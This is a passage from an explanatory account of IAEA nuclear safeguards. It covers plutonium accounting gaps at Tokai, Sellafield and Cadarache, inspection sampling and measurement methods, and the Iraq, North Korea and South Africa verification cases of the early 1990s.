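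The same difficulty arises over several years. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from the Japanese citizens' group CNIC, warns that annual figures below one significant quantity can add up to more than one. Suppose the small imaginary plant reports a MUF of 2 kg five years running, for a total of 10 kg. If the staff recalibrate every instrument each year, so the systematic errors are independent from year to year, the standard deviation of the total is about 3.9 kg and the 10 kg is well above the alarm threshold. If the same calibration errors persist, the standard deviation is about 8.4 kg and the 10 kg raises no alarm.

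### Gaps at Tokai, Sellafield and Cadarache

Large discrepancies have arisen at several plants, and Lyman and his colleagues collected the best-known cases. The ones below come from Japan, Britain and France, and none is known to have involved a diversion.

Tokai also had a plant that made fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides (MOX). Soon after it opened in 1988, operators noticed that powder was building up in the gloveboxes. PNC, the company that ran the plant, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on a device to measure the residue without opening the gloveboxes, but the results had an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. A 15% uncertainty on 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so the measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity, even if all of the plutonium was in the gloveboxes.

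The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant and spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. So most of the missing plutonium had been in the plant, but establishing this took more than two years after the disclosure, compared with a timeliness goal of one month.

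Contaminated scrap at Tokai was even harder to measure. Press reports in the mid-1990s put the amount of plutonium in it at 100 to 150 kg. Moisture and other impurities interfered with the instruments, so measurements of the worst material were off by 10 to 50%. Even at 10%, the standard deviation on 150 kg would be 15 kg and the minimum detectable loss about 49 kg, or six significant quantities. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme under which PNC would make the scrap more uniform so that laboratories could analyse samples.

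The discrepancy at Tokai's reprocessing plant was of another kind. The plant measures the plutonium in spent fuel for the first time, and the gap between its result and the reactor operator's calculation is the shipper/receiver difference. In January 2003, Japan disclosed that these differences had added up to 206 kg since 1977, about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. A few months later it gave this breakdown:

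| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal cladding of the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so exactly, since plutonium in waste and cladding is hard to measure. The 59 kg was still more than seven significant quantities, though it may never have existed. Ehinger and Johnson trace such differences partly to poor reactor calculations, and studies of Tokai's records found that the bias differed by reactor type. The IAEA later began comparing the reprocessing measurements at Tokai with the fuel fabricator's data instead of the reactor's calculation.

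In Britain, an audit published in February 2005 gave a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg at the Sellafield site. BNFL, the company that ran it, replied that the figure did not mean that any material had left its plants, and that its accounting methods were internationally approved. Lyman attributes the gap to Sellafield without naming a plant, whereas Kuperman and colleagues place it at the site's MOX plant. The type of plant affects how alarming the gap is, because the expected measurement uncertainty differs. A gap of 29.6 kg would be one standard deviation on a throughput of about 3 tonnes at a reprocessing plant with a 1% uncertainty, but on about 6 tonnes at a plutonium fuel plant, where the expected uncertainty is 0.5%.

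Operators can greatly underestimate how much nuclear material remains in their equipment. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache shut in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, cleaning crews had recovered 22 kg, and officials thought the total might reach 39 kg. Unrecorded plutonium is easy to steal because the accounts would not show the loss.

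### The leak at THORP

In May 2005, three months after the audit, the public learned of a leak at THORP, Sellafield's large reprocessing plant. A pipe feeding one of the two tanks where staff first measured the dissolved fuel had broken. About 83 cubic metres of solution had leaked inside the plant. It contained an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, and the plutonium alone amounted to nearly 24 significant quantities.

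Several of the safety instruments that should have revealed the leak were not working properly. The first warning came from BNFL's safeguards department, which noticed an unusual shipper/receiver difference in March 2005. By then the pipe had been leaking for about eight months, and confirming the cause took another month. Near-real-time accountancy was supposed to prevent such delays, and BNFL and Euratom officials had told an IAEA symposium in 2001 that it was fully operational at the plant.

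After the leak, BNFL praised its safeguards department but said that its accounting system had been designed to produce overall balances, not to track material in near real time. It recommended a new system that would do so. Lyman calls the 2001 claim a bluff. He also criticises Euratom, whose inspectors had access to the operator's accounts and apparently to process data, yet seem not to have raised an alarm themselves.

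The case supports the use of accounting, since accounting showed a loss that the safety instruments had missed. But the warning took eight months, and the timeliness goal for dissolved plutonium is at most three. The case was also an easy test in one respect, because a thief, unlike a leak, could have falsified records and stopped when someone started looking.

### What a large MUF proves

A MUF above the alarm threshold means the gap is larger than the operator's stated errors would usually produce. The cause may be residue in the equipment, plutonium in the waste, a clerical mistake, errors larger than the operator stated, or theft. Inspectors can't identify the cause from the number alone.

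Even with a detection probability of 95%, most alarms can be false if few balances conceal a loss. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 balances conceal a loss of exactly 3.29σ. Inspectors would catch nine or ten of them, but they would also get about 50 false alarms from the 990 balances with no loss, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough evidence for an accusation.

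Assuming an innocent explanation is just as risky. In 1980 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, criticised safeguards at federal reprocessing plants and described a net shortage of plutonium at Savannah River in South Carolina. The Department of Energy assumed that nobody had diverted any of it. That may well have been true, but the GAO had found that the accounting systems could not measure the material accurately enough to confirm it or rule it out.

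A small MUF doesn't prove that nothing was taken either. A thief can keep each loss below the threshold, and a dishonest operator can invent a closing inventory that makes the books balance. An operator can also overstate its measurement errors, which raises the threshold and makes a real loss look normal. The operator supplies every term in the equation and the error estimates, so the result is a weak check on the operator unless inspectors measure some of the material themselves.

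### Lyman's case and the replies

Lyman concludes that countries should not run plants of this kind unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance of detecting every significant diversion in time. He adds that the IAEA has been reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations and has let some persist for years. The record at Tokai supports his point about delays. His broader conclusion depends on whether other measures can make up for weak accounting.

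According to CNIC, the Japanese government says that they can, because inspectors use surveillance and seals as well as material balances. Johnson takes a similar view from the IAEA's side, saying that the uncertainty at Rokkasho is so large that the Agency requires additional measures, many of which it could carry out in random inspections at short notice. Ehinger and Johnson describe how work on the plant's design began with a forum of more than 50 experts from five countries, which met between 1988 and 1992. The forum recommended independent cameras and seals wherever possible, continuous monitoring of the process, and an on-site laboratory for faster results.

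Those who reply this way accept that accounting alone will miss a diversion of 8 kg at Rokkasho, and they rely on the rest of the system to detect it. Lyman finds weaknesses there too. The IAEA shares its laboratory at Rokkasho with the operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering. The system's designers said the most important reason for their success was full cooperation between the IAEA, the State and the operator, but a State planning to divert plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate fully. Kuperman and colleagues add that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a plant full of pipes, valves and pumps. But Lyman's evidence is mainly about accounting, and he has not shown that someone could get 8 kg past all the other measures at once.

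The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a view between the two. According to a passage quoted in Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant*, it found that the IAEA had neither considered that it might be unable to safeguard large plants nor shown that it could. The same office's *Enhancing the Traditional IAEA Safeguards Regime* explains that cameras and seals cannot simply replace the balance because they usually raise more false alarms than accounting does. Inspectors can resolve most of these alarms by investigating, but in the hardest cases they have to order a special stock-take. At a large reprocessing plant, the result would again be uncertain by many kilograms of plutonium.

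## How inspectors test declared figures

A dishonest operator can make a material balance close, so inspectors need their own figures. They collect most of these during or just after the annual stock-take, on a visit the IAEA calls a physical inventory verification. They also make interim visits where a timeliness goal is shorter than a year.

### The books and the count

Inspectors start with the records. They update the book inventory from their last visit to find how much material should be in the plant that day. They check the entries against weighing slips, shipping papers and the State's reports to the IAEA. They also compare the accounts with the operating records. A reactor's power history, for example, determines roughly how much plutonium its fuel should contain, so an operator who understated the plutonium would have to falsify the power history as well.

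The operator gives the inspectors an itemised list of the stock. The inspectors count the containers in the store and check the serial numbers against the list. This reveals a missing or unlisted container, but not one that someone has emptied and refilled with sand.

Two plants could also pass the same material back and forth, so that inspectors count it twice. To prevent this, the IAEA can inspect both plants at the same time. Inspectors cannot count the fuel inside a running reactor until the operator opens the core, and some reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings. If no refuelling falls within a calendar year, inspectors rely on a seal they placed on the core at an earlier visit, and check the fuel at the next opening.

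### How many items to measure

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they measure a random sample. The IAEA sorts similar items into groups and uses this formula for each group:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items in the group, β is the acceptable chance of missing a loss, and d is the fewest items someone would have to empty to obtain the goal amount. Rounded up, n is the number of items to measure.

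If inspectors measure n of the N items, the chance that they miss any particular emptied item is 1 − n/N, and the chance that they miss all d emptied items is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this second chance equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose that a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and the goal amount is 8 kg. A thief would have to empty four cans, so d is 4. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing the loss, then n = 100 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)) = 52.7, and they have to measure 53 cans. (The formula is slightly cautious. An exact calculation gives 52.)

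Measuring more than half the store is a lot of work, and the IAEA often accepts a lower chance of detection. It usually aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of picking at least one emptied item, which here would require measuring 6, 16 or 44 cans. The number of measurements also depends on the size of the cans. If the same 200 kg were in 1,000 cans of 200 g, a thief would have to empty 40 of them to take the same amount, and 73 measurements would give a 95% chance of detection. A store with 1,000 cans of 2 kg would need 528 measurements for the same chance, because four empty cans are much harder to find among 1,000 than among 100.

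The sample has to be random, because an operator who knew which 47 cans the inspectors would skip could take all 8 kg from those.

### Whole items and small losses

A thief could take a little from many cans instead of emptying a few. Inspectors would then be more likely to pick a can that is short, but the shortfall would be harder to notice. The table applies the formula to three ways of taking 8 kg from the same 100 cans, with a 5% chance of missing the loss in each case.

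| What the thief takes | Cans affected | Cans to measure | Shortfall in each affected can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in some cans | 4 | 53 | 2 kg (100%) |
| Half of the contents | 8 | 32 | 1 kg (50%) |
| A tenth of the contents | 40 | 8 | 200 g (10%) |

If the thief took 80 g from every can, any can the inspectors chose would be short, but only by 4%. The IAEA uses the term "gross defect" for a can missing all or most of its contents, "partial defect" for one missing some fraction, and "bias defect" for one missing only a small fraction.

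Inspectors do not know in advance which method a thief has used, so they divide the sample among several instruments. In this store, they might run a quick radiation check on most of the 53 cans, measure some of them more carefully, and take material from a few for laboratory analysis. The quick check would find an empty can, while the laboratory could detect a shortfall of a few per cent.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every short can they measure. If their instrument detected only 80% of short cans, the chance of finding at least one of the four empty cans would fall from 95% to about 89%.

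### Instruments and laboratories

Most measurements leave the item intact, and the IAEA calls them non-destructive assay. A gamma-ray detector measures the energies of the radiation from a container. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so inspectors can tell which isotopes are present and how enriched the uranium is.

Inspectors measure the mass of plutonium by counting neutrons. Some plutonium nuclei split on their own, and each split releases several neutrons at almost the same time. The counter detects neutrons that arrive close together and filters out stray ones, and the rate of these coincidences indicates how much plutonium is present. Uranium does this much less often, so inspectors place a small neutron source next to it to make it split.

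Spent fuel in a cooling pond is too radioactive to approach, but it makes the water around it glow blue. Inspectors view the glow from above the pond to tell real spent fuel from dummies. A newer device maps the gamma rays from inside a fuel assembly and can reveal a single missing rod.

For destructive analysis, inspectors weigh an item, take a small sample and send it to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria or to an approved laboratory in a member State. Chemists there usually dissolve the sample in acid. In one method, they add a known amount of an isotope that the sample contains little or none of, such as uranium-233, and measure its ratio to the other isotopes. If the ratio shows that the sample held 50 times as much uranium as they added, they can calculate the sample's uranium concentration and multiply it by the weight of the item to find the total. The result is accurate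 only if the sample has the same composition as the rest of the item.

Inspectors also check the operator's instruments. They watch the staff calibrate them and ask the staff to measure standards whose true values the IAEA knows.

The place where inspectors can measure most accurately is sometimes easier to cheat at than other places. *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) models plants that make 200 to 600 tonnes of reactor fuel a year from uranium enriched to 3%. At that enrichment, 2.5 tonnes of uranium contains a significant quantity. The paper assumes that inspectors can measure finished fuel assemblies with an error of about 1%, and the fuel pellets inside them with an error of about 0.1%. On 200 tonnes, a systematic error of 1% is 2 tonnes, nearly a significant quantity, while an error of 0.1% is 0.2 tonnes.

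Measuring pellets is therefore much better for the accounts, but someone could swap the pellets before they reach the finished assembly. Reardon and colleagues concluded that inspectors probably could not detect partial or small losses once the pellets were in the rods without other measures, such as cameras. Inspectors could detect the removal of whole items at any stage if they had enough staff for the checks.

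### Checking the plant against its design

All of these measurements depend on the plant being laid out as the State described it. At a reprocessing plant, for example, inspectors rely on a tank near the start of the process where the operator first measures the dissolved plutonium. Plutonium could leave through a hidden pipe upstream of that tank without appearing in the accounts, and the material balance would still close.

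Inspectors compare a new plant with the State's design information and repeat the check periodically, because an operator could alter the equipment later. They keep the right to check through shutdown and dismantling, until the IAEA has confirmed that the plant can no longer handle nuclear material.

Some checks look at how the operator uses the equipment. At some research reactors, the IAEA installs instruments that record the temperature and flow of the cooling water, and it uses these readings to calculate the reactor's power. An undeclared increase in power or running time could mean that the operator is irradiating hidden uranium to make plutonium.

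### Comparing two sets of figures

After inspectors measure a sample of items, they subtract each result from the operator's declared figure. They then scale up these differences to estimate the total difference for the whole group, which the IAEA calls the D statistic.

The imaginary fuel plant has 80 kg of plutonium on its books and 78 kg in stock. If its manager secretly removes 8 kg, a little from each can, but still reports a stock of 78 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) remains 2 kg, well within the normal error. The calculation compares two of the operator's own figures, so it cannot reveal a loss the operator has hidden by falsifying one of them.

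The 78 kg is supposed to be in 39 cans of 2 kg each. Inspectors measure a random sample and find that the cans contain on average 205 g less than declared. Over 39 cans, that is a shortfall of 8 kg.

To combine this result with MUF, inspectors add up the differences for the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock, with the same signs as in the material balance:

D = D(PB) + D(X) − D(Y) − D(PE)

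The closing stock, PE, is subtracted when calculating MUF, so overstating it by 8 kg makes D equal to −8 kg. Subtracting D from MUF gives 2 − (−8) = 10 kg, which is the MUF the inspectors' own figures would have produced, because the plant should have 80 kg and they estimate it has 70 kg. At a plant where the standard deviation of MUF is 1.9 kg, a 10 kg gap would be hard to explain as error, provided the inspectors measured about as accurately as the operator and took a large enough sample.

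A manager could also combine the two methods of concealment, for example by leaving 3 kg of the loss as MUF and covering the other 5 kg with false weights. Apart from measurement error, D is then −5 kg, and MUF − D gives the full loss of 8 kg.

Where inspectors have made no measurements of their own, MUF − D relies on the operator's figures, and any falsehood in them remains. Plutonium in waste is hard to measure, so a manager who removed 8 kg could record it as discarded in waste, and the balance would close. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" and watches for unusual trends in them.

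Measurement error limits this test too, as it does the use of MUF alone to detect losses. In Reardon and colleagues' model, MUF had a standard deviation of about 0.6 tonnes at the plant that made 200 tonnes of fuel a year. The minimum detectable loss was therefore about 2 tonnes there, below the 2.5 tonnes that contain a significant quantity, but it was about 3.9 tonnes at the 400-tonne plant. These figures include only the operator's errors. With the inspectors' measurements added to the model, MUF − D usually fell short of the planned 95% detection probability unless the plant was small or the measurements were very good.

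In *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing*, Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981) made similar calculations for a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. They considered the area where the operator separates plutonium from uranium and waste, and assumed that inspectors could measure as accurately as the operator. With a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors who closed a balance after a week had a 97% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. If the inspectors had to use some of the operator's unverified figures and test for falsification too, the chance was 94%. With a single balance after 360 days, even inspectors relying entirely on their own data had only a 20% chance.

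### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Measurements describe the material only at the moment inspectors make them. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to establish that nobody has touched the material since, so that inspectors don't have to repeat the measurements at every visit. It calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". The roughly 24,000 seals and 1,400 cameras that Xinhua reported for 2025 serve this purpose.

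A seal is meant to show that someone has opened a container, but it does not stop them from doing so. The simpler type is a single-use device on a loop of wire or optical fibre, with a number and unique markings that make it hard to replace with a copy. Inspectors check some of these on site and send others back to Vienna. The electronic type monitors its loop continuously and logs each opening. With both types, inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, because a thief could leave the seal alone and cut through the back of the container.

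Cameras monitor places where sealing everything would be impractical, such as spent fuel ponds. Radiation detectors can also work unattended, for example to count fuel bundles as they leave a reactor that refuels while running. If the State agrees, the equipment sends its data to the IAEA over a secure link. This reduces the number of visits and lets staff find out quickly that a camera has failed, rather than finding a gap of several months at the next inspection. The equipment authenticates and encrypts its data so that nobody can substitute false readings unnoticed.

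These measures are most useful where accounting is weakest. Hakkila and colleagues considered a store with 9.9 tonnes of plutonium in solution. Accounting gave only a 26% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg over a week, because the measurement error on so much plutonium was large. Sensors on the pipes and other openings in the store's walls gave a better than 95% chance of at least one alarm if someone took the 8 kg over ten days, but only a 19% chance if they took it over 360 days. The sensors were generic models with assumed performance, so these figures show only what such a system might achieve.

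If a seal is broken or a recording is blank, inspectors can't assume that the material is untouched, and they normally have to measure it again. They have to do this even though the cause may be innocent, such as a worker damaging the seal by accident or the lights failing. If they had sealed the store with the 100 cans after measuring 53 of them, one failed seal on the door could force them to repeat all 53 measurements. The operator might have to stop work in the store meanwhile.

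Repeating a measurement may be very difficult. For example, inspectors can't easily look inside a storage container of spent fuel once the operator has welded it shut. The IAEA often uses two separate systems to monitor such material, so that if one fails there is no gap in the record. It has also developed a system that compares the operator's declarations with monitoring data as work proceeds, and signals when it is safe to weld. If there are gaps in the record at many sites, inspectors may first need a new declaration to check, which is why the IAEA (2025) asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium after that year's military attacks.

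### Inspections at short notice

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. Because a week is long enough to hide some kinds of cheating, paragraph 84 lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice, at random times.

This is particularly important at enrichment plants. Many of them spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which the operator connects in groups called cascades. An operator that declares enrichment of up to 5% could reconnect the cascades to produce highly enriched uranium, and might be able to restore the declared layout before a planned visit. But the cascades are the part of the plant that operators least want outsiders to see, because the design is commercially valuable and could help another country build centrifuges.

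The compromise, known as limited frequency unannounced access, applies to centrifuge plants with a declared enrichment of 5% or less. Inspectors can enter the cascade area at short notice, look for changes, measure radiation, check seals, and take samples of uranium and surface dust. The number of visits and what inspectors may do depend on the plant's design.

At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA combines short-notice inspections with an electronic "mailbox", in which the operator might enter each day what the plant has received, produced and shipped. Inspectors then arrive on a random date and compare the entries with the material in the plant. The operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them, so any shipment could be inspected even though inspectors see only a few.

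### Limits on routine access

INFCIRC/153 also limits inspection at a plant to a maximum number of person-days per year. A person-day allows one inspector up to eight hours at the plant. The maximum depends on L, which is the plant's stock, annual throughput or potential annual production, whichever is largest, measured in effective kilograms.

| Type of plant | Maximum routine inspection per year |
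|---|---|
| Any plant with L below 5 | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Plant with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5% | 30 × √L person-days, or 450 if that is more |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × L person-days |

For plutonium, an effective kilogram is the same as a kilogram. A reprocessing plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could therefore receive up to about 2,700 person-days of inspection a year, or the work of nine inspectors if each worked the 300 days that the agreement counts as a person-year. That would be enough to keep inspectors there continuously. A plant that made 200 tonnes of fuel enriched to 3% a year could receive at most 172 person-days, if its throughput was larger than its stock. The agreement also requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards.

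The IAEA's resources are limited too. The agency reports that it made more than 3,000 verification visits to over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. In 2025 it made slightly fewer visits and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua. Massimo Aparo, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said the agency had continued to reach conclusions despite turbulent international events and limited resources, according to elbalad.news.

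The agreement also limits where inspectors can go. On a routine inspection, they may examine the required records and visit only the "strategic points" that the State and the IAEA have agreed for each plant. These points are supposed to be enough to check the declared material. For access beyond them, the IAEA has to consult the State about a special inspection and obtain its agreement. An inspector who noticed an unexplained building next to a declared plant would have no right to enter it during a routine inspection.

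## What Iraq, North Korea and South Africa showed between 1991 and 1993

Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, had many buildings that IAEA inspectors never entered. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha about twice a year to check a few stores and laboratories and the fuel of two research reactors, one built by the Soviet Union and one by France. The fuel matched Iraq's accounts, including in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

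Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a weapon. They relied mainly on the calutron, a machine that sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned the method as inefficient. By 1990 Iraq was installing calutrons in a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a near copy at Ash Sharqat. Other Iraqi teams were developing centrifuges, and Iraq declared neither this work nor the work on calutrons.

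Inspectors had little chance of seeing it, because routine inspections took them only to the agreed strategic points. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, write that the IAEA at that time drew its conclusions about each plant separately. Inspectors who found all the declared fuel at Tuwaitha had met their goal there, and the IAEA did not ask whether Iraq had undeclared material anywhere else.

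The IAEA did routinely look for secret production at declared research reactors, but in Iraq it also missed this kind of production. Iraqi scientists made fuel from undeclared uranium, irradiated it in the Soviet-built reactor, which inspectors visited, and separated a few grams of plutonium. This was less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, far below what inspectors were trying to detect.

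### What came to light after the war

After a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors far wider access than any safeguards agreement does. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Robert Kelley (2023), who was one of those inspectors, describes a quasi-military operation against a highly uncooperative government, for which the IAEA had to bring in outside specialists on weapons and centrifuges.

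Iraq at first denied having an enrichment programme. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July, and on 18 July the IAEA's board condemned Iraq for failing to declare nuclear material and activities. Iraq had built much of the plant it needed to produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, but had not come close to producing that much.

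The inspectors learned only in 1995 that Iraq had also planned to use its declared fuel. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha and make one weapon by about April 1991. The most accessible fuel contained roughly 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, close to one significant quantity. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped the work before Iraq extracted any, and inspectors accounted for the fuel after the war. Removing it from the country was still hard, and Kelley recalls that environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing what they called nuclear waste.

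If Iraq had carried out the plan, the next inspection would probably have revealed the missing fuel, but inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq might have had months to work on the uranium before anyone noticed. The safeguards on declared material were therefore weaker than their clean record suggests. But Iraq left the declared fuel alone for years while it spent heavily on secret plants, and turned to the fuel only when it faced war. This is some evidence that inspections deterred diversion, though they may also have encouraged Iraq to work where inspectors did not go.

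### Dating North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. By then the country had been running a reactor at Yongbyon for about six years. The reactor used natural uranium as fuel and graphite to slow the neutrons, a design well suited to making plutonium for weapons.

North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May 1992, and Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, visited a week later. At Yongbyon, his hosts showed him a large unfinished plant for separating plutonium, which they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled buildings bigger than a standard reprocessing plant. He said the inspectors felt uneasy and took a lot of samples.

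North Korea declared a little under 100 g of separated plutonium, about an eightieth of a significant quantity. According to a history on the UN's website, officials said they had extracted it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation, or campaign, in 1990. Inspectors could confirm the amount by weighing it. To find out whether North Korea had separated more, they wiped surfaces in the laboratory with cloths to pick up traces of plutonium, and took samples of the declared plutonium and the liquid waste.

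The traces could be dated. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years or so. Reprocessing removes the americium, and then it starts to build up again. If the plutonium was clean when it left the process, the ratio of the two after t years is approximately:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

In mid-1992, plutonium separated a year earlier would have contained about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241. After two years there would have been about 10, and after three years about 16. These figures ignore the decay of the americium itself, which has a half-life of more than 400 years. The ratio does not depend on the size of the sample, so a speck of dust is enough to date the separation.

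North Korea had declared only one campaign, in 1990, which should have left plutonium of a single age. Instead, the IAEA's analyses pointed to campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. An apparently older sample could have an innocent explanation, because plutonium looks too old if the operator failed to remove all the americium. But poor separation can't make plutonium look younger than it is, so the traces from 1991 meant that someone had separated or purified plutonium after the declared campaign.

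The mixture of plutonium isotopes gave a separate check. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 captures a neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Reprocessing does not change the proportions, so the plutonium product and the small amount of plutonium left in the waste should match if they came from the same fuel. The IAEA reports a mismatch between the declared plutonium, the waste solutions and its analyses, which suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

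None of this showed how much plutonium North Korea had separated. A gram and a kilogram separated from the same fuel on the same day leave traces with the same ratios. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) notes that the IAEA could not tell whether the discrepancy was in grams or kilograms. The same article combines inspection findings with intelligence to suggest that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kg, which is between less than one significant quantity and more than one and a half. The amount depends on how much fuel North Korea had removed from the reactor during a long shutdown in 1989, when no inspectors were present.

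### The two waste sites

The waste could have helped determine how much plutonium the operator had separated. When an operator dissolves spent fuel, the radioactive fission products mostly end up in the waste, in quantities that depend on how much fuel there was and how long it spent in the reactor. Suppose the tanks held the fission products of 10 tonnes of fuel, and each tonne had contained 500 g of plutonium. The operator would have had about 5 kg to separate. A declaration of 90 g would account for only about 0.2 tonnes of that fuel.

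American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold waste from reprocessing. The IAEA asked to see them, but North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work. In February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection. INFCIRC/153 allows one when information from the State and from routine inspections is not enough for the IAEA to do its job, so the IAEA did not need to believe that the sites held hidden plutonium. It wanted samples of the waste to find out what had happened in the laboratory.

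North Korea responded over the following months by resisting each step:

- **25 February 1993.** After a briefing that included the satellite images, the IAEA's board decided that access was "essential and urgent". Under the safeguards agreement, this wording allows the board to require a State to act without delay.
- **12 March.** North Korea gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal.
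- **1 April.** The board found that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion, and reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council.
- **11 June.** North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

The agreement lets the board act when the IAEA can't rule out diversion, so a State can't avoid a finding by withholding evidence, though it can continue to withhold the evidence afterwards. The Security Council called on North Korea in May to comply but imposed no sanctions, and Nuclear Monitor's *Accident and metallic plutonium in N.Korea* (1993) reported that North Korea again refused inspectors access to the waste sites in mid-August. The newsletter also reported suspicions that North Korea had converted plutonium into metal.

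In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors select and preserve the rods that could have shown the reactor's operating history. Richard Hooper, who had managed the IAEA's reform programme, wrote in the agency's bulletin in 2003 that the agency still could not draw any conclusion about whether North Korea's initial report was complete. By then North Korea had again announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear device.

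### Why special inspections are so rare

Kelley (2023) counts only two cases in which the IAEA carried out or attempted a special inspection: Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Romania's new government had itself told the IAEA that the previous regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985. North Korea is therefore the only case in which the IAEA attempted a special inspection against a State's wishes, and it did not get in.

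Kelley argues that the IAEA has in practice forfeited its right to demand access by not using it, because a demand now risks a major diplomatic crisis. The agency prefers what he calls transparency visits, which let it raise questions privately and let the State present its cooperation as voluntary. This can get inspectors into a building sooner than a public confrontation would. But a State can decline an invitation without breaching its agreement, so the method works best where the State already wants to clear its name.

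### Reconstructing South Africa's uranium

South Africa was such a State, though it was slow to disclose its past weapons programme. It had completed six nuclear weapons and made the uranium core of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. Workers melted down the highly enriched uranium and had returned it all to the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) by 6 September 1991. The country's safeguards agreement entered into force ten days later. In its initial report, South Africa declared the material it held once the agreement was in force, but did not mention that some of it had been in bombs.

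IAEA members asked the agency to verify that this report was complete. According to Hooper, the IAEA had previously assumed, tacitly, that an initial report left nothing out. In the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), a team of senior safeguards staff described how it did this verification. The team found the AEC's first offer of records insufficient, and the AEC agreed to supply more. Many records went back to the mid-1970s, although the agreement required plants to keep them for only five years. The team checked randomly chosen entries for consistency and looked closely at periods when production had risen or fallen.

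The central calculation was a balance of uranium-235 at the pilot enrichment plant, which had made all of the country's highly enriched uranium. Enrichment separates isotopes without creating or destroying them, so the uranium-235 that enters in natural uranium must leave in either the enriched product or the depleted uranium, known as tails. If the feed contained more uranium-235 than the declared product and tails together, some of the product might be hidden.

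The AEC had measured its enriched uranium carefully, but it put a low value on the tails and had no formal programme for controlling the accuracy of their measurement. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, shows how much this mattered. The plant left about 370,600 kg of tails in some 600 cylinders, and their uranium-235 content varied from 0.2% to 0.6%. The AEC put the average at 0.456%, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Natural uranium contains 0.711%, so the amount that went into enriched product was roughly:

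(0.711% − 0.456%) × 370,600 kg = 945 kg of uranium-235

The uncertainty in the tails alone was 0.071% of 370,600 kg, or about 263 kg. Two standard deviations came to 526 kg, or 21 significant quantities.

To estimate how much of the product was available for weapons, Cochran grouped the tails by what the plant was doing when it produced them.

| What the plant was doing | Estimated tails |
|---|---|
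| Starting up, before any product came out | 37,000 kg |
| Enriching fuel for the SAFARI-1 research reactor | 13,900 kg |
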